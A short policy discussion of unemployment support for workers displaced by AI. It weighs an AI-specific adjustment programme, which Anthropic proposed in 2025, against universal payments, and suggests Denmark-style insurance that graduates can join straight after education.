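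Some proposals would create a programme for people who lose their jobs to AI. In October 2025 Anthropic included help modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance in a list of policy ideas, along with taxes on the use of AI. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in which of these ideas governments adopt. Officials running such a programme would have to decide whether AI caused each layoff, which could delay payments until workers' savings had run out. Employers' stated reasons for layoffs are also unreliable, and employers could change them if payments depended on them. Paying everyone who has lost a job, whatever the cause, avoids these problems but costs more.

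The largest gap in unemployment support is for people who never get a first job, since they have no earlier wages to base a benefit on. Denmark lets people join an unemployment insurance fund as soon as they finish higher education, at a lower benefit rate. A similar scheme elsewhere would reach many of the young people whom AI seems to affect most. It would probably prevent little crime directly, since few graduates turn to crime, but it could let graduates wait for suitable work instead of taking jobs that less educated people need.
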